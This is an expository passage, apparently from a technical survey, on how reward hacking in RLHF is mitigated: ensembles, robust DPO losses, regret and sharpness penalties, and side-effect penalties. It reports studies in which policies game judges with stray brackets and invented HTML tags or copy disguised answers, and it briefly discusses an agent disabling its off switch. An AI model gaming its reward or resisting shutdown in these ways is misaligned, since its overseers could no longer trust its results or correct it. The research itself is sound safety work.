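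Designers can make the adversary weaker if they know more about the reward. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Against this weaker adversary, the worst case was positive in both settings where the researchers trained it, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. They then let the adversary use the features of the actual true reward, including the political cost of lockdowns, which the pandemic proxy leaves out. The worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The positive guarantee had depended on a complete list of features, and the list is incomplete when designers omit part of the true reward.

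### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

Every limit in this section is an average over the reference policy's behaviour. Reward errors on actions the reference policy never takes add nothing to that average, so the adversary can make the true reward for those actions arbitrarily bad. In theory this does no harm, because the chi-squared divergence, the KL divergence and the largest ratio are all infinite for any policy that takes them. But in practice a discriminator estimates the ratio from samples, and its estimate is finite, so the penalty may not rule those policies out.

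Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's traffic policy spent about 0.04% of its time on behaviour that the fully trained discriminator classified as absent from the reference policy. With the exact objective, this share was zero. They detected no such behaviour for any method in the pandemic and insulin simulators, but they suspect that the discriminator may have missed it.

The tomato world is small enough to check policies against 1,000 sampled episodes. The policy trained with the exact objective spent 0.001% of its time on state–action pairs that never occurred in the sample, and ORPO's policy spent 25 times as much. If the true reward on those pairs were a million standard deviations below average, the worst case would fall from −1.4 to about −11 for the exact objective and from −1.5 to about −250 for ORPO. The correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't limit how low the true reward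 on those pairs could be, so any limit has to come from knowledge of what the agent could do at its worst.

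## What do pessimistic reward models and preference losses assume?

A penalty on distance from the reference policy treats a response's reward as uncertain when the reference policy rarely produces that response. Developers can also estimate uncertainty from the reward model itself, for example by training several reward models and lowering a response's score when they disagree. The adversary may then choose among the rewards that are consistent with the models, or with the human comparisons used to train them.

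### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained *ensembles* of five reward models on the same comparisons. The members differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The researchers tried these rules for combining the scores of a response:

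- *Mean*: take the average score.
- *Minimum*: take the lowest score.
- *Mean minus variance*: take the average and subtract a coefficient c times the variance of the scores.

The minimum overrates a response only if every member does. But it corresponds to an adversary that picks the least favorable member separately for each response, and this adversary is stronger than one that must pick a single member for all responses. Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 2. The minimum is 0 for both, although a policy that gives each response half the time would average 1 whichever member is right.

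Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. In some runs they flipped 25% of its labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, true reward eventually declined under the mean rule but not under the other two.

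In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing reward. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of these rules from one adversary. They treat the reward of a single response as uncertain, with distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. The adversary may replace p with another distribution q, but it pays κ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The worst case is

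$$\min_q\ \big(\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big)\;=\;-\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big]$$

This is the earlier problem of finding the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary multiplies each score's probability by e^(−r/κ) and rescales, which shifts weight toward the members with low scores.

The result approaches the mean as κ grows, because the penalty for shifting weight increases, and approaches the minimum as κ goes to zero, because the penalty vanishes. If p is a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ, which is the variance rule with c = 1/(2κ). For other distributions, the variance rule is only an approximation.

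The usual KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving probability between responses. Here the penalty applies to the adversary for moving probability between possible scores of the same response, and it doesn't depend on the reference policy. A response that the reference policy gives very often can therefore lose much of its score if the ensemble members disagree about it, whereas a KL penalty would hardly affect it.

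Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten members, of which eight rate a suspect response highly and two don't. Suppose the scores are 1 and −1, so the variance is 0.64:

| Rule | κ = 1 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exact formula | 0.18 | −0.84 |
| Mean minus variance/(2κ) | 0.28 | −2.6 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 |

At κ = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two lowest-scoring members from 20% to 65%. At κ = 0.1, it puts nearly all the weight on them, while the variance rule gives −2.6, which is lower than any member's score and so can't be produced by reweighting the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores are too little data to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

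They set κ equal to the KL penalty strength λ "for simplicity", though they acknowledge that the two can differ. This choice matters a lot because, with K members, the exact formula exceeds the minimum by at most κ log K. For five members and κ = 0.05, that is 0.08, so the formula is nearly the same as taking the minimum. In one of their reinforcement learning experiments, Coste and colleagues used a variance coefficient of 0.1, which corresponds to κ = 5. The KL penalty that worked best with the variance rule was 0.01, so their adversary was far weaker than it would have been with κ equal to λ.

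Under the Bayesian explanation of the KL penalty, uncertainty has the opposite effect. Averaging the evidence term, e^(r/λ), over the possible rewards gives a response the effective reward λ log 𝔼ₚ[e^(r/λ)]. In the example with λ = 1, this is 0.81, above the mean. The Bayesian and adversarial explanations lead to the same policy when the reward is a single known number, but they differ on whether uncertainty should count for or against a response.

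### When the members are wrong together

If every ensemble member's score for a response rises by one point, the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the exact formula all rise by one point. An error that all members share therefore enters the combined score in full for any κ, and the ensemble protects only against errors on which its members disagree.

Suppose all five members of an ensemble overrate flattery by one point, and each also makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The minimum of their five scores is on average 1.16 points below the mean. This average reduction is the same for honest and flattering answers, so flattery keeps its one-point advantage.

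Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much ensemble members' errors overlap. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per size and task. On data like the training data, these models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

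Ensembles helped more when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models chose among 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged the summaries, so these figures may be too favorable. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all shared their pretraining.

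Even separate pretraining left serious errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the mean of an ensemble and looked for changes in style:

- A chat assistant put about half of its answers in list form. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers had this form, and raters preferred them no more often than they rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones.
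- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

The lists are an extrapolation error, because nothing in the ratings was a reason to reward them, yet the ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensemble members tend to disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad answers but to disagree too little on answers far from the training data, where optimization takes the policy.

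They also found the minimum inferior overall to the other rules. Using the minimum requires the members' scores to share a baseline. Human comparisons determine only differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. If the members use different constants, the lowest score may simply come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training every member to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

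Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) studied a policy trained on the mean of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. They proved that the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, at a rate of 1/√n. If that average model is biased, the policy converges to one trained on the biased model. The guarantee can also be very weak when λ is small. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.05, their general upper bound on the constant multiplying the error is about 5 × 10¹⁸.

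### A supervised loss as an adversary

Developers who train on preferences directly have no ensemble to consult, but the comparisons themselves show which rewards remain possible. The usual model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, says that people prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))). Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines this with the reward that a KL-penalized policy implies, λ log w plus a constant, where w is again the ratio of new to reference probability. For a pair in which raters preferred a, the loss is

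$$\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),\qquad m=\lambda\log\frac{w(a)}{w(b)}$$

The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is logistic regression, with m as the margin.

This loss compares only the responses in the data. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with responses a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, which favors a over b, and the reference policy gives a and b equally often. Any policy that never gives b minimizes the loss, including one that gives c half the time.

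Their remedy starts from an adversary that chooses the reward model. The adversary tries to make the policy look bad, but it must also fit the human comparisons:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big(\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\big)+L(r)\Big)$$

Here L(r) is the average Bradley–Terry loss of the reward model r on the data, and η sets the weight on the policy's value relative to that loss. The baseline policy π_b is needed because the data only contain information about differences in reward. If many comparisons show that a response is good, the adversary can't lower that response's reward without fitting the comparisons badly. But it can lower the reward of c without worsening the fit, because no comparison involves c.

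The objective turns into a simple loss as follows:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that this leaves the solution unchanged if the set of reward models satisfies certain conditions, for which being compact and convex is enough.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is the usual one under a KL penalty, and its penalized reward is λ log Z.
3. Replace r with λ log w + λ log Z for that policy. The terms with log Z cancel, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

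The remaining objective is to minimize

$$\text{DPO loss}\;+\;\eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[-\log\pi\big]$$

The added term is an ordinary supervised loss that trains the model to imitate the baseline. If the baseline consists of the responses raters preferred, the best policy in the example always gives response *a*.

The guarantee covers errors from having too few comparisons. With N comparisons, the policy's shortfall relative to any policy whose responses the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But the guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the reward models considered and that raters choose according to it. If raters prefer flattery, rewards that penalize flattery fit the comparisons poorly, so the adversary is penalized for choosing them. The supervised term then also trains the model to imitate flattering answers.

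Liu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The probability of the preferred responses fell sharply during ordinary DPO training, and fell less with the supervised term. GPT-4 chose the new models over the DPO models 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from only 150 examples, so neither is clearly different from 50%. Scores on two public chat benchmarks also rose, mostly by small amounts.

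### Mislabelled pairs

Another group of methods assumes that some labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, supposed that chance flips each label with a known probability ε below one half. They compared two corrections. Write L for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and L′ for the loss with the label reversed:

$$\text{label-smoothed: }(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon L'\qquad\quad\text{unbiased: }\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

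Label smoothing treats every recorded preference as slightly uncertain. The unbiased loss subtracts the expected effect of randomly flipped labels, so its average over the flips equals the DPO loss on the clean labels.

The two corrections move the policy in opposite directions. Suppose people prefer one kind of answer 90% of the time and ε is 0.1, so the recorded labels favor it 82% of the time. A flexible enough model trained with plain DPO learns a preference rate of 82%. With label smoothing it learns 76%, which is further from the true rate but more cautious. With the unbiased loss it recovers the 90%.

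The unbiased loss needs more data as the noise increases. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified policy, in which a flip rate of ε multiplies the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). This factor is 1.25 for ε = 0.1 and 5 for ε = 0.4. The error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a flip rate of 0.4 requires 25 times as many comparisons as clean labels would. In experiments on movie reviews and chat data, their method withstood injected label noise better than plain DPO and label smoothing.

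Random flips are noise, one of the five kinds of reward failure, and the correction depends on that randomness. Suppose the recorded labels favor flattering answers 82% of the time because raters like flattery. With ε = 0.1, the unbiased loss corrects for some of the other 18% as if they were random flips, which trains the model toward a 90% preference for flattery. This strengthens the raters' shared bias, whereas label smoothing weakens it slightly.

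*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) argues that plain DPO is somewhat robust to noise in individual data points but weak against flipped pairs. It adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts in training. The paper also argues that a smaller λ makes DPO more stable against uncertain data. A larger λ gives more protection against errors in a reward model, so whether to raise or lower λ depends on which problem the developer is more worried about.

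### Regret instead of worst-case reward

Pessimism can discourage improvement as well as exploitation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore proposes minimizing worst-case regret, where regret is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy under the same reward function. A reward function that gives every policy a low reward lowers the worst-case reward but causes little regret.

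The method uses a Wasserstein limit on how far the rewards can move. For each prompt, this reduces to a simple condition, that the absolute changes to all the responses' rewards add up to at most δ. The adversary who minimizes reward spends the whole budget on the response the policy gives most often, so the penalty is δ times the policy's largest probability. The worst-case regret is

$$\delta+\max_i\,(r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$$

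where rᵢ is the proxy reward of response i and πᵢ is its probability. For two responses with proxy rewards of 1 and 0 and a budget of 2, the criteria choose different policies:

| Probability of each response | Worst-case average reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Worst-case reward favors an even split, which ignores the proxy's ranking altogether. Worst-case regret favors the first response three to one.

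The paper proves that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the policy chosen by regret earns at least as much true reward as the one chosen by worst-case reward. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top response would earn the most true reward, so the theorem favors the less cautious criterion in a case where no caution is needed. If the proxy ranked the two responses in the table in the wrong order, the even split would do better.

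In training, the method gives a bonus to responses with a high proxy reward and a low probability. Single responses have tiny probabilities, so the algorithm rescales them within each group of sampled responses and rescales the budget to match. Taken literally, the default setting allows total errors of 2.5 points times the number of possible responses, and the exact solution would spread probability almost evenly over all of them. The experiments therefore test a reward bonus based on the theory rather than the policy that the theorem describes.

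The researchers trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and used a separate reward model as the judge. The table shows each method's highest true reward, measured as the improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs. GRPO and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Peak true reward |
|---|---|
| Regret, with a smoothed bonus and a growing budget | 1.43 |
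| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the bonus on a single response | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Ensembles did worse than ordinary training here, whereas Coste and colleagues found that they helped. This is possibly because Coste and colleagues compared rewards at the end of training, after optimizing against a single reward model had often made the policy worse, while this table compares peak rewards. A developer would need to know the true reward to stop at the peak. The researchers also used the stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune other settings, so the regret method's advantage may be smaller in practice.

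The paper leaves the KL penalty out of its objective because the penalty limits the damage but "does not repair the proxy itself". The method still measures the KL divergence and enlarges the adversary's budget as the policy drifts. The paper justifies this with an inequality that bounds the average reward error by the KL divergence plus an exponential average of the error under the reference policy, much like the average that determines the KL penalty's floor. The bonus doesn't repair the proxy either, because it depends only on proxy rewards and the policy's probabilities. A flattering answer and an honest one with the same score and probability receive the same bonus.

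## What does a penalty on sharpness assume?

A reward model can have odd spots where a trivial change to a response, such as an extra bracket, raises the score a lot. If a policy gets its reward from such a spot, even a slight change to the policy should remove much of that reward. Some researchers therefore penalize *sharpness*, meaning how quickly the reward falls when the policy's weights change a little. Unlike a KL penalty, this lets training move the policy far from the reference policy, as long as it ends up somewhere flat.

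### An adversary that changes the weights

The best-known method of this kind comes from ordinary supervised learning. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted models that do better on new data, and looked for weights surrounded by other weights with a uniformly low loss. *Sharpness-aware minimization*, or SAM, solves

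$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)\;\approx\;\min_\theta\ \big(L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights and ρ for the adversary's budget. The left side is adversarial training with the shift moved from the inputs to the weights. The right side comes from the same straight-line approximation as the penalty on input gradients, and the worst shift goes a distance ρ along the gradient. In practice, the algorithm takes this harmful step, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

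Suppose a model has a single weight and the proxy reward has two peaks. The first peak has a height of 1, and the reward falls by 50 times the squared distance from it. The second has a height of 0.8, and the reward falls by half the squared distance. An adversary who can move the weight by 0.1 reduces the reward to 0.5 at the first peak and 0.795 at the second, so the flatter peak is the better choice.

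At the top of either peak, the slope is zero, and so is the gradient penalty. But at a distance of 0.1 from the top, the slope is 10 on the sharp peak and 0.1 on the flat one. Training rarely settles exactly on a peak, because it takes steps of finite size and estimates gradients from samples, so the penalty makes the sharp peak harder to stay on.

This adversary can move the weights a distance of at most ρ, but it can't change the reward. SAM's uncertainty set therefore contains no reward errors. SAM protects the proxy reward against small changes to the model. Claiming that it also protects the true reward requires a further argument about how sharpness relates to reward errors.

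The length of a weight change is also a crude measure of how much the policy changes. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) point out that two policies with similar weights may behave quite differently. Their method for simulated robots instead limits the KL divergence between the original and shifted policies, which worked better than limiting the length. They interpret the shift as pessimism about the policy's own weights, which are uncertain when the agent has little experience. In a simplified setting, they show that the shift gives rare unsafe actions more influence on the update.

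### From a small gradient to an accurate proxy

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Johannes Ackermann and colleagues supply an argument that connects sharpness to reward errors. Ideally, they would penalize the reward model's prediction error on the responses the policy currently gives. Measuring that error would require new human comparisons throughout training, so they penalize the gradient instead:

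$$\max_\theta\ \Big(J(\theta)-\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2\Big),\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]$$

To justify the substitution, they argue in three steps.

1. *A small gradient leads to a flat optimum.* The change in average reward between two nearby settings of the weights is at most the distance between them times the steepest slope along the way. If the slopes are small, no small change to the weights can lower the reward much.

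2. *At a flat optimum, near-identical responses rarely get very different scores.* Changing the weights shifts the policy's typical response. If such shifts hardly lower the reward, the proxy must be nearly level around that response. Two responses that differ by at most δ can then have scores more than K apart only if at least one of them lies far from the typical response, which is unlikely. (The step needs weight changes that can move the typical response in every direction, and a proxy whose slope doesn't change too abruptly.)

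3. *Fewer such pairs mean a more accurate proxy.* Suppose the true reward changes by at most M points per unit of distance. Two responses within δ of each other then differ by at most Mδ in true reward, and if the proxy puts them more than K apart, with K above Mδ, it must be wrong about the pair. Writing σ for the logistic function and P for the share of such pairs among the policy's responses, the proxy's preference loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

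$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(M\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

For example, suppose two answers differ only in formatting, and their true rewards are at most 0.5 apart, but their proxy rewards are more than 3 apart. The proxy then predicts that people prefer one of them over 95% of the time, when the true rate is at most 62%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

The formula gives a lower bound on the error, so removing every such pair brings the bound to zero but doesn't show that the error is small. Suppose the reward model adds a tenth of a point for each flattering phrase. Similar responses get similar scores, so no pair violates the smoothness condition, but the reward model still favors flattery. The argument works only for hacks that the proxy scores much higher than similar responses.

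Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty may favor a broad but wrong optimum. In that case, they say, the penalty could even cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would falsely reassure developers. They hadn't seen this happen and knew of no proxy with such an optimum. A reward model that consistently scores longer answers higher seems to me a plausible candidate.

The theory also assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy samples them from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. But language models generate discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. The researchers suggest measuring distance by meaning, but they concede that the true reward may not be smooth when only one answer is right. If the right answer is 18, for example, 17 is close to it by most measures but still wrong.

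Image generation fits the theory better, because pixel values vary continuously and small changes to them usually don't affect what people see. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image models, training them with gradients from a reward model flattened against small changes to both the image and the weights.

### A hack that always works is flat

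A simple case shows how a gradient penalty affects a hack that isn't a spike. Suppose a policy chooses between an honest answer with reward 0 and a hack with reward 1, and a single weight sets the log-odds of the hack. If the policy hacks with probability p, its average reward is p, and the slope of that average with respect to the weight is p(1 − p).

| Probability of the hack | Average proxy reward | Slope | Penalty |
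|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001λ |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0625λ |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001λ |

The penalty is largest when the policy hacks half the time and almost vanishes once it nearly always hacks, because small changes to the weight then have little effect. A policy that hacks 99% of the time incurs the same penalty as one that hacks 1% of the time, and earns far more reward. In this example, a penalty with λ below about 5.2 only slows the shift toward hacking. A stronger penalty stops training before the hack rate reaches 21%, but it would do the same to the honest answer if that were the one rewarded.

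### Results in language models

Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The first experiment trained the models to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm, a data set for chat assistants. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers.

In the second, the models solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K data set. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model served as the judge. Given the correct answer, it scored each response for correctness, and training used this score and rewards for formatting. The researchers then measured the true accuracy and repeated the experiment, replacing the judge with a rule that checked the answer. The table gives win rates for the 3-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm and accuracies for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

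| Training | AlpacaFarm | GSM8K, model as judge | GSM8K, rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to inflate the judge's scores with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. This looks like the kind of hack the theory describes, since the same answer without the brackets would presumably score much lower. In a run with a smaller model, the gradient also grew just as the hacking began.

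The comparison with KL is less clear-cut. In the GSM8K experiments, the researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty, and they tried a higher learning rate for the gradient penalty, which helped. On AlpacaFarm, they repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradient penalty beat KL every time, but by only 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so a bias in those preferences would not have shown up.

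Some of the benefit is probably unrelated to reward errors. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by about 3 points even with the rule-based check, where a stray bracket could not get a wrong answer accepted. The researchers attribute this to more stable training and less focus on the easy reward for correct formatting.

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, found another benefit when they applied SAM to mathematics training with automatic checks. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%. Its accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same, at 15.2% compared with 15.6%. They attribute the rise to greater variety among correct solutions. They didn't test for reward hacking.

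The penalty adds little to training time. It requires a second gradient at slightly shifted weights, much as SAM does. In one of the mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

### Resetting the reference

The same researchers found that a modified KL penalty can also lead to flatter optima. With *reference resets*, training runs under a KL penalty for a fixed number of steps, then makes the current policy the new reference and continues. They tested this on the summarization task of Stiennon and colleagues, with a large reward model standing in for people. Summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty of tuned strength. Resets also helped two of the three other models and made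 no real difference to the third (82.0% compared with 82.5%).

The KL penalty's threat model can't explain the gain. If training finds the best policy each time, every round multiplies the probability of a response by a factor of e^(r/λ), up to rescaling. After k rounds, the policy is the same as under a single penalty of strength λ/k toward the original reference. Five rounds of training with resets at λ = 0.3 should therefore match an ordinary penalty of 0.06. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

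Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward leveled off. As it shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its weights, and the reward model predicted preferences between the policy's summaries more accurately. The next round could then start from a region where the reward model was more reliable.

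These quantities could all have moved together because training settled down, so their correlation doesn't prove that flatness made the proxy more accurate. An experiment with an explicit gradient penalty is better evidence, because the researchers varied the penalty's strength. Stronger penalties led to lower prediction error, and strong ones brought the error below its starting value, which neither KL penalties nor resets did.

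### Hacks that outlast the penalty

A few months later, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a less favorable test. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems whose prompts contained the correct answer in disguise, for instance as a problem ID, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

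| Training | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharpness penalty | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (five) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

The gradient penalty and SAM delayed the hack but didn't prevent it, as in the two-answer example. Copying works on every problem, so a model that has learned to copy reliably gains nothing from a small change to its weights. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) likewise found that training a tiny model suppressed wrong answers accepted on few prompts more than those accepted on many. Deng and colleagues' results are preliminary and cover one model and one loophole, and a stronger penalty might have delayed the hack for longer.

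Their own method restricts the direction of updates instead of penalizing the gradient's size. They first train the model briefly on clean examples, record the main directions in which its weights move, and then confine reinforcement learning to those directions. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, also found direction informative. They compute a gradient for each answer, discard its length and sort the answers into two groups. On programming problems with a similar loophole, this identified hacks with an F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms, of around 80%. (These are gradients of the answer's probability, so the result doesn't test the penalty directly.)

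Both methods use information that a sharpness penalty lacks. One needs training examples without the loophole, and the other needs someone to inspect a few answers from each group and decide which group uses the loophole.

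## What do penalties on side effects assume?

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no incentive to avoid breaking a vase on the shortest path. A sharpness penalty doesn't correct this omission, because a robot that breaks the vase earns its reward just as reliably after a small change to its weights. An ensemble of reward models doesn't help either if every model omits the vase.

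Designers can't list everything that a robot should leave alone, so some researchers penalize changes to the world in general. They reduce the reward at each step by λ times the deviation of the current state s from a *baseline* state s′, such as the room as the robot found it. The crudest measure of deviation is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this measure gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It also fails when the task itself can't be undone. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette incurs the full penalty with the first egg, so setting fire to the kitchen doesn't increase the penalty.

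### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues therefore measured how much harder it becomes to reach each possible state. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is

$$d(s;s')=\frac1n\sum_{x}\max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s',x)-\mathrm{reach}(s,x),\,0\big)$$

where the sum runs over all n states x. If the agent heads for x as fast as it can and needs N steps, reach(s, x) is the average of γ^N, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, it is the probability of ever arriving.

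In a room two squares deep and three wide, a robot starts at the top left, its target is at the top right, and a vase stands on the square between them. While the vase is whole, the robot can be on five squares. Once the vase is broken, it can be on all six, so there are 11 states. At the start the robot can reach all of them, but after breaking the vase it can reach only six. With γ = 1, the deviation is 5/11, or 0.45. Going around takes two extra steps and leaves every state reachable. If each step costs 0.1 points and the penalty applies once, the robot goes around whenever λ is above 0.44.

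The measure is higher for two broken vases than for one, but each additional vase adds less. If the vases stand on shelves, each one that breaks halves the number of reachable states, so the deviation is 0.5 after one vase and 0.75 after two. The tenth adds less than 0.001.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, trains the agent on

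$$r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where r is the proxy reward and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. (The 2019 version also rescales the penalty so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.)

Suppose the room has two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for every step the vase is whole, and the other gives a point for every step the robot spends at the top right. Each step counts 10% less than the one before.

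| First step | Attainable points: whole vase | Attainable points: top right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Walk into the vase | 1 | 8.10 | 4.9 |
| Start going around | 10 | 6.56 | 0.36 |

The penalties total 5.4λ for the direct route and 1.6λ for the detour. Even ordinary movement incurs a penalty, because it brings the robot closer to some goals and further from others.

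AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and it can disable the switch. Staying on increases what the agent can achieve under almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also get in the way of desirable changes.

### What the baseline takes for granted

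Each choice of baseline assumes that a different part of the world is already as people want it.

| Baseline | What it assumes is acceptable | Bad behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Taking a dish off a sushi belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | Whatever would have happened if the agent had never acted | Saving a vase from falling off a belt, collecting the reward, then putting the vase back |
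| Stepwise inaction | Whatever happens if the agent stops acting now | Leaving a door open so that the wind knocks over a vase |

The sushi case is an example of *interference*, in which the agent blocks a change that other people are making. The vase on the belt is an example of *offsetting*. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent can end the penalty by letting it break.

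Stepwise inaction, which AUP uses, removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing on that step only. To include delayed effects, the designer can simulate what would follow if the agent then stayed idle. The door example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows a remaining problem. An agent on its way to the shop incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. A broken vase is then the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

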